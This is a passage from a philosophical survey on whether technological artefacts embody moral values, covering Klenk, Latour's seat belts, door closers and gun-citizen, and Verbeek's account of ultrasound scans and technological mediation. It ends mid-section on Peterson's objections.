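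On Klenk's account, an artefact embodies a moral value if and only if it gives some people, in some conditions, an ability that we have reason to welcome or to oppose. An AK-47 makes it easy to kill, which we have reason to oppose, so the rifle is morally bad. It stays bad even in a locked cabinet, because it offers this ability whether or not anyone uses it. This is close to David Morrow's argument that technologies make actions easier or harder, but Klenk draws a conclusion about the value of the artefact itself.

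Klenk has two objections to accounts based on designers' intentions, both directed mainly at van de Poel and Kroes. The first is that we often can't find out what the intentions were. A designer may choose wood for a handle because it is cheap, grows nearby or feels nice, and the handle looks the same in each case. Design documents help, but an engineer could copy somebody else's device exactly and write down a quite different purpose. Two identical objects would then embody different values, and nobody could tell them apart by examining them. The second objection is that a designer's past intentions can't change, so an artefact could lose its original value by ceasing to work but could never acquire a new one. For example, people have used portable cassette players to listen to sermons, which changes what the players do for their owners but not what their designers intended.

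The complaint about finding out people's intentions seems weaker than the complaint about change. Historians do discover people's intentions, though the long argument about Moses shows that this can be difficult. Identical objects can also differ in value because of their histories, as a banknote and a perfect forgery do.

Tollon accepts most of Klenk's account but thinks it leaves out the user's psychology. A glass of water affords drinking to everyone, but only a thirsty person feels drawn to drink it. One person may see a forest path as a way out of the forest, and another may see it as the way home. Tollon therefore distinguishes affordances that connect with what a person cares about from those that are merely available, and grades them by their "force", from inviting to demanding. Both an AK-47 and a handgun afford killing, but Tollon considers the AK-47 more demanding.

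The account needs some such grading, since otherwise everything that can kill would be equally bad. But Tollon ranks the rifle above the handgun because designers made the rifle to be as lethal as possible, while one might argue that a small handgun is only for self-defence. This is a claim about designers' intentions, which the account was supposed to do without. Lethality is also different from psychological pull. A man in a quarrel may be more tempted by the pistol in his pocket than by a far deadlier rifle at home.

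### Three guns

The accounts are easiest to compare on particular guns. Take a military assault rifle, a target pistol and a gun with a trigger that small children can't pull. The pistol has a light trigger and a grip shaped to the hand, and is made for shooting at paper. The third gun, Allchin's example, has a two-part trigger that takes adult-sized hands and mature coordination to work. Suppose all three guns work as their makers intended.

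| Account | Assault rifle | Target pistol | Gun with child-resistant trigger | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Poel and Kroes | Bad if its makers designed it for killing, good if they designed it for defending people, perhaps both | Neutral, because accuracy is not a moral value | Embodies children's safety, along with any value the rest of the gun has | What the designers aimed at and achieved |
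| Miller | Embodies a value, since rapid fire has little justification apart from combat | No verdict, because accuracy justifies its special features | Embodies children's safety, since the trigger has no other reasonable justification | Whether the features have another justification |
| Heyndels | Depends on its makers' purpose and on what most users do with it | Neutral as long as most owners shoot at targets | Embodies safety, unless it does harm that nobody foresaw | Purpose, later use and unintended effects |
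| Klenk, with Tollon's amendment | Bad, because it makes killing easy | Bad to a lesser degree, because it can also kill | Bad in an adult's hands, much less so in a small child's | What people can do with it, and how strongly it tempts them |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the trigger. All four allow us to say that this gun is better, in one respect, than an otherwise identical gun without the safety feature, but for different reasons. For van de Poel and Kroes the trigger adds a value, while on Klenk's account it removes an ability that would have been bad. On Heyndels's account, the trigger could also acquire a harmful function that nobody intended, if parents trusted it so much that they left loaded guns lying around and older children found them.

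All four accounts can also treat the rifle as value-laden, but it's less clear which value it has. Its designers may have wanted to kill enemy soldiers *in order to* defend their country, in which case killing and defence both describe their aim. Klenk calls the AK-47 bad because it enables killing, but a rifle also enables people to resist an invasion, which many of us would welcome. Judging the rifle as a whole requires a view about when killing is justified, which none of the accounts supplies.

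The target pistol shows most clearly the difference between judging an artefact by its makers' intentions and judging it by what it can do. It was designed for shooting at paper, but it can also kill. Judged by intentions, the pistol is as neutral as a bread knife. Judged by abilities, it is a milder version of the rifle. The first view seems wrong to ignore what anybody holding the pistol could do with it. But the second would also count against many harmless-looking things that could kill, and we don't usually think badly of those.

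### Countless values

The main objection to the affordance account is that it gives artefacts too many values. Klenk illustrates it with a comic short film about a murderer who spends years attacking his victim with a spoon. Strictly speaking, a spoon affords killing, but it also affords eating soup, digging, making music and many other things, some good and some bad. This is Pitt's complaint about too many values, applied to users' abilities instead of designers' decisions.

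Klenk replies that affordances matter to different degrees. We should ask how many people could do the thing with this artefact, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. The spoon scores close to zero. An AK-47 has disvalue on earth, but one drifting through empty space plausibly loses it, because nobody has any practical interest in judging rifles there. Klenk doubts that anyone can define "normal" without making value judgements, but he hopes our practical interests are enough to settle particular cases.

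This deals with the spoon but not with the kitchen knife. In a normal kitchen, most adults would have a fair chance of killing someone with a kitchen knife if they tried. To avoid calling the knife bad, Klenk could say that people don't normally use knives that way, but then his verdict depends on how people actually use the knife. Or he could say that the good of cooking outweighs the risk, but then he needs a way of adding up an artefact's values, which he hasn't given.

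I don't think the objection defeats the account, though it does limit it. The account is better for comparing artefacts feature by feature than for judging whole objects. We can say that the two-part trigger stops a four-year-old from firing the gun, and that this is good, without knowing whether the gun is good or bad overall. Designers probably need judgements about features more often than judgements about the whole object.

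### Changed uses

Van de Poel and Kroes could answer the complaint about change by saying that only the *realised* value changes. Dynamite would then still embody whatever value Nobel designed into it, even when people used it for murder. This is consistent, but it makes embodied value much less interesting. A shopkeeper deciding whether to sell dynamite wants to know what customers will do with it, and Nobel's intentions are a poor guide to that.

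They could also reply that they call their conditions sufficient and leave open whether those conditions are necessary, so an artefact might acquire values in other ways, including through later use. But their treatment of the knife and the hygrometer seems to require that the conditions be necessary. They deny that a hygrometer embodies the protection of paintings because that isn't part of its function, and this doesn't follow if an artefact may embody values in other ways.

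Heyndels handles change better by counting what most users do as well as what the designer wanted. But this makes the value of one object depend on what people do with others like it. If bank robbers took up the target pistol in large numbers, the target pistols in sports clubs would all become morally worse, even though nobody had altered them. Defenders of neutrality might welcome this result, since they argue that the good or bad lies in how people use things.

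Klenk allows that his account is compatible with the idea that designers' intentions also give artefacts values. This seems sensible, because we can judge an artefact by what people made it for, what they can do with it or what they mostly do with it. The target pistol does well when judged by its purpose and less well when judged by what people can do with it, and there may be no further fact about which value is really the pistol's own. A critic of neutrality needs only some of these judgements to be about the artefact and not only about people. The badly made pacemaker is a good reason to think that some are, since it is bad for the patient even if its makers had excellent intentions and its users do everything right.

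### AI systems

Torben Swoboda and Lode Lauwaert argue that AI agents can embody values in a way that ordinary tools can't, because the model that guides an agent's decisions can contain representations of values such as fairness and honesty. Such representations come closer than any dike does to meeting Pitt's demand to be shown the value. But an ethics textbook also represents fairness without being fair, so the argument has to depend on how the representations affect the agent's decisions. Klenk's *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) treats AI more like other artefacts. In his view, generative systems make it easy for people to experience their output as if an agent had produced it, and this matters morally whether or not the system has any intentions.

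## Latour: the person with the gun is a new actor

Latour thinks we should look at what people and things do together, rather than ask what is good or bad about a single artefact, as theories of embodied value do. In his view, when someone picks up a gun, both the person and the gun become different. He developed this idea using more ordinary objects.

### Belts, doors and speed bumps

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour describes getting into his car in a bad mood and deciding to break the law by driving without a seat belt. A red light flashed and an alarm sounded. He usually gives in after ten seconds, but this time he held out for twenty. He asks whether the morality was in him or in the machine that made him obey a law he had accepted when he got his licence. He then imagines engineers connecting the ignition to a sensor in the belt so that the car won't start until he buckles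 up, as American regulators briefly required in the 1970s. He could have a mechanic disconnect the sensor. The engineers could respond with a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes, which he could escape only by driving with the door open.

Latour calls what the engineers want to happen a *programme of action*, and what people do to get around it an *antiprogramme*. He compares studying a device without its antiprogrammes to watching only half of a tennis court.

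His next example is a door in Paris where, one freezing February, somebody put up a notice saying that the "groom", an automatic door closer, was on strike. To find out what a thing does, Latour suggests imagining what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, they would have to knock a hole in the wall and then rebuild it behind them. Hinges let them push the door open, but they forget to close it and the heat escapes. A porter could close it, but porters cost money and sometimes fall asleep. A strong spring is cheaper, but it slams the door, and visitors who don't know about it get bloody noses. A hydraulic piston closes the door gently, using energy that each visitor supplies by pushing it open.

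Latour calls handing over a task this way *delegation*. Delegation also creates new demands on the door's users. They have to be quick to get past the spring, and fairly strong to open a door with a piston, so his grandmother and little nephews couldn't get in without help. He calls these demands *prescriptions* and credits the idea to Akrich.

Akrich (1992), in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects*, argued that innovators build a vision of the world, including its future users, into the technical details of an object. She called the result a script. Her chapter appeared alongside Latour's in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). One of her examples is a solar lighting kit for developing countries. The designers worried that users would damage the kit, so they gave it non-standard plugs and sealed batteries and left out a separate switch. They also kept the wires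 short, because long ones would have made it work less well. When Akrich went to Africa, she found that people had trouble fitting the kit to their rooms and couldn't buy spare parts outside the capital. The contractor who installed it had forbidden them to call a local electrician. The kit suited only a very docile user. Akrich says she hadn't realised the importance of the plugs before she left Paris.

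A script in Akrich's sense can therefore be wrong about the people who will use the object. The word now often means just the behaviour an artefact invites or requires. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Latour?*, a course text from the University of Twente, explains it this way and adds that users don't automatically do what the designer had in mind.

Latour's best-known example of a script is the speed bump, which the French call a "gendarme couché", or policeman lying down. A university wants drivers to slow down so that they don't endanger students. A sign would appeal to drivers' consciences, but a bump gives them a selfish reason to slow down, to protect their suspension. The head of the university sees cars slowing down and doesn't mind why. Latour insisted that the bump does more than convey a message. "The sleeping policeman will break your damn car," he told Berreby, who profiled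 him for the magazine Lingua Franca in 1994.

### The missing morality

The title of Latour's essay refers to the missing mass that some cosmologists look for because they can't find enough mass in the universe to balance their calculations. Latour thinks sociologists have a similar problem. They look for social ties and moral rules strong enough to hold a society together, but find only weak-willed people who often ignore the rules. Moralists despair at the same people. Latour replies that both groups have left out the seat belts, door closers and speed bumps to which we have delegated "values, duties, and ethics". If we count these, he says, the total amount of morality has grown enormously.

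Latour is right that if we judged a town's concern for pedestrians only by what drivers say and feel, we would overlook the speed bumps, which somebody had to want and pay for. People also behave better with such devices than without them.

But what Latour counts may not be morality. A driver who buckles up to stop a noise complies with the law without caring about it. Latour could answer that most good conduct is habit, and that a driver who buckles up without thinking is hardly more virtuous than one who does it to stop the noise. That is a fair point, but the habitual driver may have formed the habit for a reason, and can explain it to a child. Latour's account also doesn't distinguish good prescriptions from bad ones. He calls prescription the moral side of mechanisms, but the door that kept out his grandmother also prescribed. By this measure, a turnstile that excluded people of one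 race would add as much to the sum of morality as a seat belt does.

Latour later withdrew some of this. In *Morality and Technology* (2002), he describes his desk, where one drawer opens only when the other two are completely shut. He obeys this rule twenty times a day and says there is no moral law he applies more strictly. But he then accepts the sociologist Louis Quéré's criticism that saying objects "oblige" or "authorise" us doesn't show that they have moral dignity. Latour says he had not exactly meant to claim this, and that he had exaggerated somewhat because other sociologists had such contempt for material things.

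### The gun, step by step

Latour's passage about guns is in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, the sixth chapter of *Pandora's Hope*. It begins with the two slogans. Latour calls "Guns kill people" *materialist* because it explains the killing by the gun and its material parts. On this view, the gun makes a law-abiding citizen dangerous. He calls the NRA's reply *sociological* because it explains the killing entirely by the person. The gun does no harm in a good person's hands and only makes a crook's killing more efficient. Latour is amused that the NRA uses a kind of explanation more common on the Left.

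He admits that these are caricatures. Materialists really mean, he says, that carrying a gun changes people, so that someone who would only have been angry may become a criminal. What we are therefore depends partly on what we have in our hands. The NRA thinks that people are already good or bad, and that a gun speeds up what they do without changing what they want.

Latour then tells a story. Someone is angry and wants revenge but can't get it, perhaps because he isn't strong enough, so he makes a detour and gets a gun. Latour treats the person and the gun as two agents that combine to form a third, and asks what goal the third will pursue. There are three possibilities:

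1. *It pursues the person's original goal.* The gun is then just a tool, and the NRA is right.
2. *It pursues the gun's goal.* The person is then just a means of carrying out what the gun is for, and the materialists are right.
3. *It pursues a new goal that neither had before.* Latour thinks this happens more often than the other two. His example is a person who only wanted to injure somebody but, with a gun in his hand, wants to kill.

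Latour calls this change of goals *translation*. His "goals" include what engineers call functions, so a gun can have a goal without having wishes. But if a gun's function is to kill people, his example seems to fit the second possibility, because the person has taken over the gun's goal. The Twente course text avoids this problem by describing the gun's function as shooting and the person's aim as revenge, so killing is a new goal for both. Whether the goal is new therefore depends on how we word the function, as it did with van de Poel and Kroes's dike and knife.

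Latour then argues that the person and the gun together form a new actor, a "citizen-gun" or "gun-citizen". The person is different with the gun in hand, and the gun is different from what it was in the drawer or the armoury. A good citizen becomes a criminal, and a sporting gun becomes a weapon. How much the person changes depends on their other associations, so Latour's argument doesn't imply that every gun owner becomes a killer.

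Latour uses the word *actant* for anything that plays a part in an action, since it sounds odd to call a gun an agent. The word also lets him redescribe both the gunman and the gun. He could replace the gunman with unconscious motives or a class of unemployed people. He could describe the gun as a product that the gun lobby puts into children's hands, or as a trigger, a spring and a firing pin. He concludes that neither people nor guns kill, and that the various actants must share responsibility for the action.

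### Four meanings of mediation

Latour gives technical mediation four meanings. The gun story illustrates the first, *interference*, in which using a thing changes the goal a person started with.

The second is *composition*, in which several agents together carry out an action that we usually credit to one of them. A chimpanzee wants a banana, finds a stick, discovers it is too blunt and sharpens it. Latour writes that the chimp plus the sharp stick "reach" the banana, and draws attention to the plural verb. He thinks headlines are wrong to say that man flies, because flying also takes airports, planes, launch pads and ticket counters. He thinks it is just as wrong to say that a B-52 flies, because it is the US Air Force that flies.

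Latour says that we may call one participant the prime mover, but we still need all the others to explain what happened. He is answering the objection that people make computer chips but no computer has ever made a person. His point is true, but defenders of neutrality can accept it. Pitt says that people kill using guns, knives and cars, which already mentions both the person and the tool. To show that the gun is more than a tool, one would have to show that it changed what the person wanted, which brings us back to interference.

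The third meaning is *the folding of time and space*. Nobody notices the overhead projector during a lecture. When it breaks down, repairers gather around it, and what seemed to be one thing turns out to have many parts, each made by people at other times and places. Latour calls the process that hides these parts and their origins *blackboxing*.

The fourth is *delegation*, which Latour considers the most important. Engineers turn their request to slow down from words into a concrete speed bump, which stays on the road after they have gone home. This is why he says the bump isn't really made of matter but is full of engineers, chancellors and lawmakers.

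### What Latour does and doesn't claim

Brey (2005) notes that examples like Latour's seat belts and hotel keys (weighted so that guests will leave them at the desk) tempt people to say that artefacts have agency. But in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* Latour says that purposeful action and intention belong to institutions. They may not be properties of objects, but they aren't properties of humans either. On his account, an abandoned gun is a piece of matter, and an abandoned gunner is a human being but not a soldier. He wants to stop using the distinction between subjects and objects, and to describe how people and things exchange properties. He denies that he wants to extend subjectivity to things or to treat people like objects.

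Latour claims that action always belongs to an association of several actants, so he doesn't think that a gun kills by itself. Nor does he think that it has intentions. Someone who quotes him in support of "Guns kill people" has misunderstood him, since he rejects both slogans for the same reason.

The example of the soldier shows only that some intentions depend on institutions. Nobody can be a soldier without an army, just as nobody can cash a cheque without a bank, but wanting to hit someone doesn't seem to need an institution, and it certainly doesn't need a gun.

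### Does the goal really change?

Latour offers no evidence for his claim that people who want to injure someone start wanting to kill when they pick up a gun. He states it in a parenthesis, as something the reader will recognise. There are at least two ways to understand the claim.

We could read Latour's claim that the person with the gun is a new actor as a claim about psychology. It might then be false, and researchers could test it by giving some people guns and others harmless objects, as experimenters on aggression have done. The NRA would deny the claim on this reading, so Latour would be right to treat it as the point at issue.

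Or we could take Latour's claim as a new description of facts that everybody accepts. A man who would have broken someone's nose shoots him instead. If the "goal" of the man and the gun is whatever the two together tend to bring about, then it has changed, because the gun has changed what they can bring about. The NRA could agree with this without changing its position. But on this reading, it doesn't follow that the man wanted something different.

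The same ambiguity affects Latour's remark that you are a different person with a gun in your hand. Some of his examples are changes in the thing itself, as when a silent gun becomes a fired one. But other changes are only in how someone is related to others, as when a sleeping woman becomes an aunt because her sister has a baby. A person who picks up a gun becomes armed, and perhaps a danger to others, in something like the same way. We need a further reason to think that his character or desires have changed too.

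Latour's other cases suggest that artefacts often don't change what people want. He wanted to drive without a seat belt, and he says he still wanted to when he gave in to the alarm. He complains about his desk drawers even after ten years of using them the way their design requires. He says a speed bump changes the driver's goal from protecting students to protecting the car, but adds that few drivers would have responded to the first goal anyway. A reckless driver who brakes for the bump has probably never wanted to damage the car. The bump gives the driver a new reason to slow down by connecting speed with something the driver already cared about.

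In all three cases the device changes what people do but leaves their wishes much as they were. The gun is supposed to change their wishes too, and it may. Someone who knows he can't win a fight may never seriously consider killing until a gun makes it possible, and then he may be tempted. But the seat belt and the speed bump give us no reason to think the gun has this effect.

### Intending and causing

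The sociologists of science Collins and Yearley (1992) attacked this whole way of writing about things in *Epistemological chicken*, which discusses Latour's door closer together with a paper about scallops by his colleague Michel Callon. They accused Latour and Callon of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism, that is, of letting nature and machines explain what people think and do. The door closer invites this charge because, to say what it does, Latour has to say what would happen without it, and the obvious people to ask about that are engineers. Sociologists who wanted an independent view of technology would then have to take the engineers' word for how it works. Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, answered that their approach was the only way out of a quandary their critics had got themselves into.

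Latour has a good defence against the charge of determinism. He explicitly rejects the idea that we can infer people's behaviour from the machines they use, and his essay is full of people who get around them. For example, he describes a Berlin door key that is meant to make tenants lock up behind them. After opening the door, they can only get the key back by pushing it through the lock and turning it again from the other side. But a tenant can also turn the key while the door is still open, and the bolt then stops the door from closing and leaves the building open.

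Latour's *symmetry*, the practice of describing people and things in the same terms, is harder to defend against the complaint that it loses the difference between intending something and causing it. The gunman meant the victim to die, whereas the firing pin only struck the cartridge. Latour anticipates this objection, and writes that the difference between action and behaviour isn't a basic, natural one, and that describing something as a character or as a mechanism is a choice of style.

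This is plausible for a door closer, where it makes no practical difference whether we call it lazy or broken, but much less plausible for a killing. Whether the gunman intended the death affects what he will do next, whether he committed murder or had an accident, and whether we can talk him out of it, which we can't do with a gun. Latour says it doesn't matter whether the person enlists the gun or the gun enlists the person, but his own story needs somebody who is angry and wants revenge before the gun is involved. He never gives an example in which the gun has a goal first.

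Latour could reply that symmetry is only a starting point. He says that his inquiry may end with fully formed subjects and objects, and that he doesn't want to erase the differences between the members of a collective. This is sensible advice for researchers, because people who assume from the start that only humans matter will probably never look at the plugs on a lighting kit. But if the difference between intending and causing returns at the end of the inquiry, we can use it to judge the gunman, and we no longer have a reason to say that it is "neither people nor guns that kill".

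### Techniques change ends as well as means

In the 2002 essay, Latour extends the point about the gun to technology in general. He thinks we change the end when we change the means, so we are mistaken in usually treating the means as a matter for technology and the ends as a matter for morality. Someone who picks up a hammer sees many possibilities that weren't there before. Latour says that people who want to keep their intentions exactly as they are should stay away from technology.

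His new reason for this is that nobody fully knows what a device will do. Towns install traffic-calming devices for a simple purpose and end up with people in hospital, or with disputes that reach France's highest administrative court. Latour therefore distinguishes an *intermediary*, which just passes on what somebody put into it, from a *mediator*, which changes what was put in. He thinks techniques are always mediators and look like intermediaries only when we have got used to them.

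Much of this concerns side effects, which aren't in themselves changes in people's goals. Latour points out that switching on his computer connects him with the French nuclear industry and its waste, but using the computer doesn't make him want to produce nuclear waste. Still, the general claim is more believable than the claim about the gun, because it allows time for people's desires to change. Someone may buy a camera to remember a holiday, and a few years later choose holidays for the photographs they can take. It would be odd to say the camera had only helped this person do what they had always wanted.

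Latour also gives morality a new role. He says technology closes black boxes so that we can stop thinking about what is inside, and morality makes us keep reopening them to ask whether we have treated something as a mere means. Kant asked this only about human beings, but Latour would also ask it about the oak that supplied the handle of his hammer and the villages where the government would like to bury its nuclear waste. He thinks the question leads us to prefer techniques that we can still undo. This is a better account of morality than the one in his earlier essay, even if we don't share his concern for the oak. A door closer can make people behave well, but morality also involves asking whether they should have to be strong enough to open the door.

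## Verbeek: technologies help to form moral decisions

Latour's examples are mostly about what devices get people to do. Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks devices also affect how people see a situation, and so what they think they ought to do. His theory combines Latour's account of action with the American philosopher Don Ihde's account of perception. Verbeek calls this influence on action and perception *technological mediation*.

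### Perception and action

Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, starts from Martin Heidegger's description of someone using a hammer. While the work goes well, the person attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer, which becomes an object of attention only when it breaks. Heidegger concluded that a tool in use is a link between a person and the world. Ihde distinguished several kinds of link, and Verbeek takes over two of them:

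- In an *embodiment relation*, people perceive the world through a device as if it were part of their body. Someone wearing glasses looks through them, not at them.
- In a *hermeneutic relation*, people read the device. A thermometer doesn't make anyone feel cold. It gives a number, which they have to interpret.

Either way, the device changes what people perceive. Ihde says it *amplifies* some aspects of the world and *reduces* others. An infrared camera can show whether a tree is healthy, but its picture leaves out most of what the naked eye would see. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, gives the example of radio telescopes, which detect radiation that nobody can see, so there is no unaided view to compare with the picture. Earlier philosophers in phenomenology had hoped to describe things as they really are. Ihde gave up that hope and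 studied how devices shape people's relations with the world, an approach he called *postphenomenology*.

To explain how technologies shape action, Verbeek borrows Latour's ideas of scripts and translation, and adds that devices *invite* some actions and *inhibit* others. For example, someone who buys a microwave to prepare meals quickly ends up regularly eating instant meals alone. This is more believable than Latour's story about the gun, because it describes a habit that could form over months rather than a sudden change of mind.

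### One device, several uses

Ihde calls a device *multistable* if people can settle into using it in several ways. The telephone and the typewriter, for example, began as aids for people who were hard of hearing or blind. Verbeek (2008), in *Morality in Design*, adds that people used the first cars, which went 15 kilometres an hour, mainly for sport and to treat lung disease. Cars could change the relation between home and work only after people saw them as long-distance transport.

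Devices also have unexpected effects when people use them as the designers intended. Young people with mobile phones made fewer appointments, because they could call each other at any time. Revolving doors keep out the cold, but they also keep out people in wheelchairs.

So for Verbeek a device has no fixed moral effect, and a claim about what it does to people has to specify which people and which use. Theories of embodied value were mostly meant to describe the device itself.

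### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. When he wrote, Dutch clinics offered two routine scans. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, established the age of the fetus and measured the fold at the back of its neck, whose thickness indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at 20 weeks, checked the whole body for defects, from heart conditions to a cleft lip. Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the 24th week, so parents still had time to consider one after the second scan.

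An ultrasound scanner turns reflected sound waves into a picture that somebody has to interpret, which makes this a hermeneutic relation. On the screen, a fetus weighing 30 grams can look as big as a newborn baby. The picture leaves out the mother's body, so the fetus seems to float in space. Parents can learn its sex and start using its name, and they often put a print in the album as the baby's first picture. Verbeek argues that this leads people to treat the fetus as a person, separate from its mother.

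The scan also presents the fetus as a possible *patient*. Software measures its body, and the parents learn its risk of various diseases from the measurements. Pregnancy becomes a medical process that professionals need to monitor, and a congenital defect becomes a form of preventable suffering.

The parents' roles change too. The mother used to have special knowledge of her unborn child, but now professionals know more. People may begin to see her body as an environment that could harm the fetus, and to monitor how she lives. Fathers often feel more involved, and their employers give them time off for a scan more readily than for a visit to the midwife.

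For Verbeek, the most important change is that parents now have to decide whether their child will be born. Once the test is available, refusing it is also a choice, and a very deliberate one where most people think refusal is irresponsible. Even a couple who only want to know the due date may find themselves trying to read the practitioner's face. The first test can also lead to a second decision, because the neck measurement gives only a risk. To be certain, the woman needs an amniocentesis, which according to Verbeek causes a miscarriage in about one case in 250. Couples who have one accept a risk of losing a healthy child to avoid having a disabled one, whether or not they think of it that way. Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018), in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*, trace this idea to Ihde, who wrote that modern technologies impose a "decisional burden".

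The scan doesn't determine what the parents will decide. It may encourage abortion by revealing a defect, or discourage it by making them more attached to the fetus. Campaigners against abortion and some legislators use ultrasound pictures to discourage it. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws that require a woman to be shown images of her fetus before she has an abortion. These laws are based on the assumption that seeing the fetus changes how she will act towards it.

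Verbeek offers little evidence about what parents do. He cites a 2006 report in the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* that the 20-week scan seemed to have led to more abortions for minor defects such as a harelip. But his argument that refusing the test is a choice requires only that parents know about the test and could have it, so it doesn't depend on such evidence or on any assumption about how parents feel when they see the picture.

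The scanner example combines two effects. The picture may make the fetus seem more like a baby, and the medical information, with the options that come with it, makes parents face a decision. Verbeek makes a stronger case for the second effect, which doesn't depend on perception, since a blood test that produced no picture would force the same decision on parents. It does depend on the law, because the scanner alone wouldn't make them decide about an abortion if the law didn't allow one.

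### The gun and its holder

Verbeek finds some truth in both slogans about guns. He says that nobody would hold a gun responsible for a shooting, but that fewer fights would end in murder in a society without guns. A gun makes its holder a potential gunman and the other person a potential victim. He concludes that when somebody is shot, we should attribute agency to the shooter and the gun together.

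Two years earlier he had followed Latour more closely, writing that a gun translates "take revenge" into "kill that person". His later claim is weaker. A man with a gun is a potential gunman even if he has no wish to shoot anyone, so Verbeek no longer has to show that picking up the gun changed what the man wanted. But if Verbeek means only that the man is now able to shoot, the NRA can agree, just as it could agree that a ladder makes its owner a potential burglar. To say more, Verbeek has to claim that the gun changes how its holder sees the quarrel or the other person.

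Miller doubts that such claims hold for everyone. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and to him it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager. He knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying it. Miller asks which experience is more valid, and how people who know guns only from films could judge.

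Miller offers this as a friendly criticism, and Verbeek can answer it by appealing to multistability. A rifle that the army makes someone carry differs in use from a gun that a frightened teenager carries in a dangerous neighbourhood. But then Verbeek can say only how guns affect certain people in certain circumstances, not how they affect the people who hold them in general, and he would need more evidence than a few people's recollections to find that out.

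### What Verbeek says about agency

Selinger, in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, introduced a 2012 symposium on Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology*. The critics were Ihde, Ibo van de Poel and Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Eindhoven. Ihde largely agreed with the book, though he doubted that designers could plan the moral effects of devices that people use in so many ways. In reply to the others, Verbeek set out his view of moral agency. It has three parts:

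1. Things are not moral agents by themselves.
2. Human beings are not moral agents by themselves either.
3. Moral agency is the result of interactions between humans and things.

Verbeek thinks people and things contribute in different ways. He thinks only people can take responsibility, and he doesn't want to blame cars for accidents. He also rejects Latour's practice of describing people and things symmetrically. He thinks we should *distinguish* between them without *separating* them, because neither could be what it is without the other.

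Hardly anyone disputes the first part, at least for things like guns and scanners, but the second is much more surprising. Verbeek defends it by arguing that a moral agent needs intentions and some freedom, and that people have neither independently of the things around them.

### Intention and freedom

Philosophers use "intentionality" in two ways. In ethics it means the ability to form intentions, and in phenomenology it means that the mind is always directed at something when it sees or thinks. Verbeek connects the two by arguing that what people intend to do depends on how things appear to them, which often depends on a device, as when parents make a decision after seeing a scan.

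Verbeek also points out that the Latin *intendere* means "to direct", and says that artefacts have intentions in this sense because they direct what people do and experience. He accepts that they can't act deliberately. He then says that, strictly speaking, there is no technological intentionality, only a "hybrid" intentionality that belongs to people and things together.

Verbeek's most extreme example is a man with Parkinson's disease, whose case a Dutch medical journal reported in 2004. Doctors had put an electrode in his brain, which greatly relieved his symptoms, but he lost his inhibitions, had affairs and spent too much money. He wasn't really aware of the change until doctors switched the device off, which left him bedridden again. With the device off, he decided to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have it switched on and be protected from himself. Verbeek thinks the intentions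 the man had with the device on belonged to something half human and half technological.

Yet the man was able to decide what to do about the device, which is close to what Verbeek means by freedom. He defines freedom as a person's ability to relate to what determines them. If freedom meant the absence of outside influences, he argues, nobody would be free. For example, wide roads, gentle bends and powerful engines already encourage people to drive too fast, including those who object that a speed limiter would take away their freedom.

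He takes this idea from Michel Foucault's late work on the ancient Greeks and Romans. According to Foucault, they tried to give their sexual passions a form they could approve of, rather than denying them or simply following a list of prohibitions. Verbeek thinks expectant parents can do something similar with ultrasound. They can use it only to find out the due date, or they can have every test, or none. They can also ask about the risk of Down's syndrome to prepare for a disabled child, but refuse an amniocentesis. Parents can decide what part scans will play in their lives, even though they can't choose to live in a world without them.

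This is the most convincing part of Verbeek's theory, and van de Poel, who rejects his account of agency, accepts it. But it doesn't support the claim that people and artefacts share freedom. The parents can think about the scanner and decide how to use it, but the scanner can't do the same with them, and Verbeek himself says that, on his definition, freedom can't be attributed to artefacts. He replies that artefacts provide the surroundings in which people are free. They do, but that doesn't mean they share in this freedom, just as a gymnasium doesn't share in the fitness of the people who exercise there.

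### Peterson and Spahn's reconstruction

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, restate Verbeek's argument as three premises and a conclusion:

- *Premise 1.* Artefacts actively help to shape how people perceive the world and act in it.
- *Premise 2.* Humans and technologies no longer exist separately.
- *Premise 3.* Technologies have intentionality.
- *Conclusion.* Moral agency is distributed over humans and artefacts.

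They reject all three premises. Artefacts affect people, they say, but the designers and sellers are the ones who are active. Solar-powered satellites would still exist for decades if human beings died out, so artefacts and people do exist separately. A path through an Alpine valley directs walkers but has no intentions.

Their objections to the first and third premises are largely about words. Verbeek agrees that artefacts do nothing deliberately. In his reply to the symposium, he also points out that nobody developed ultrasound to change how people think about abortion. Even if we call the scanner passive, its designers' decisions don't fully explain how it changed pregnancy.

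The second premise matters more. Peterson and Spahn consider a more charitable reading of it, that technologies help to determine what counts as a subject or an object. They reply that this confuses the origin of a belief with its justification. What the Pope says affects many people's moral beliefs, but it doesn't follow that the Pope and those people don't exist separately. Similarly, a scan may lead parents to believe that a fetus is a person, but that doesn't make the belief true.

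This is a good objection, because Verbeek writes that ultrasound gives the fetus "a new ontological status", which seems to mean that it changes what the fetus is. He also relies on the distinction. When he says that the fetus looks much bigger on the screen than it is, he assumes that it has a size that doesn't depend on the picture. He could answer that being a person is different from having a size, and depends partly on how others treat you. But he would need a separate argument for that, because facts about ultrasound don't establish it.

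### Mountains, legs and Newspeak

Peterson made three further objections in the symposium. First, he takes a passage where Verbeek says that binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners share in intentionality because they help to shape people's experiences, and replaces the technologies with "mountains". Climbing the Matterhorn gives people experiences they couldn't have had otherwise, so by Verbeek's test the Matterhorn shares in intentionality too. People make binoculars on purpose, but Verbeek doesn't include this in his test.

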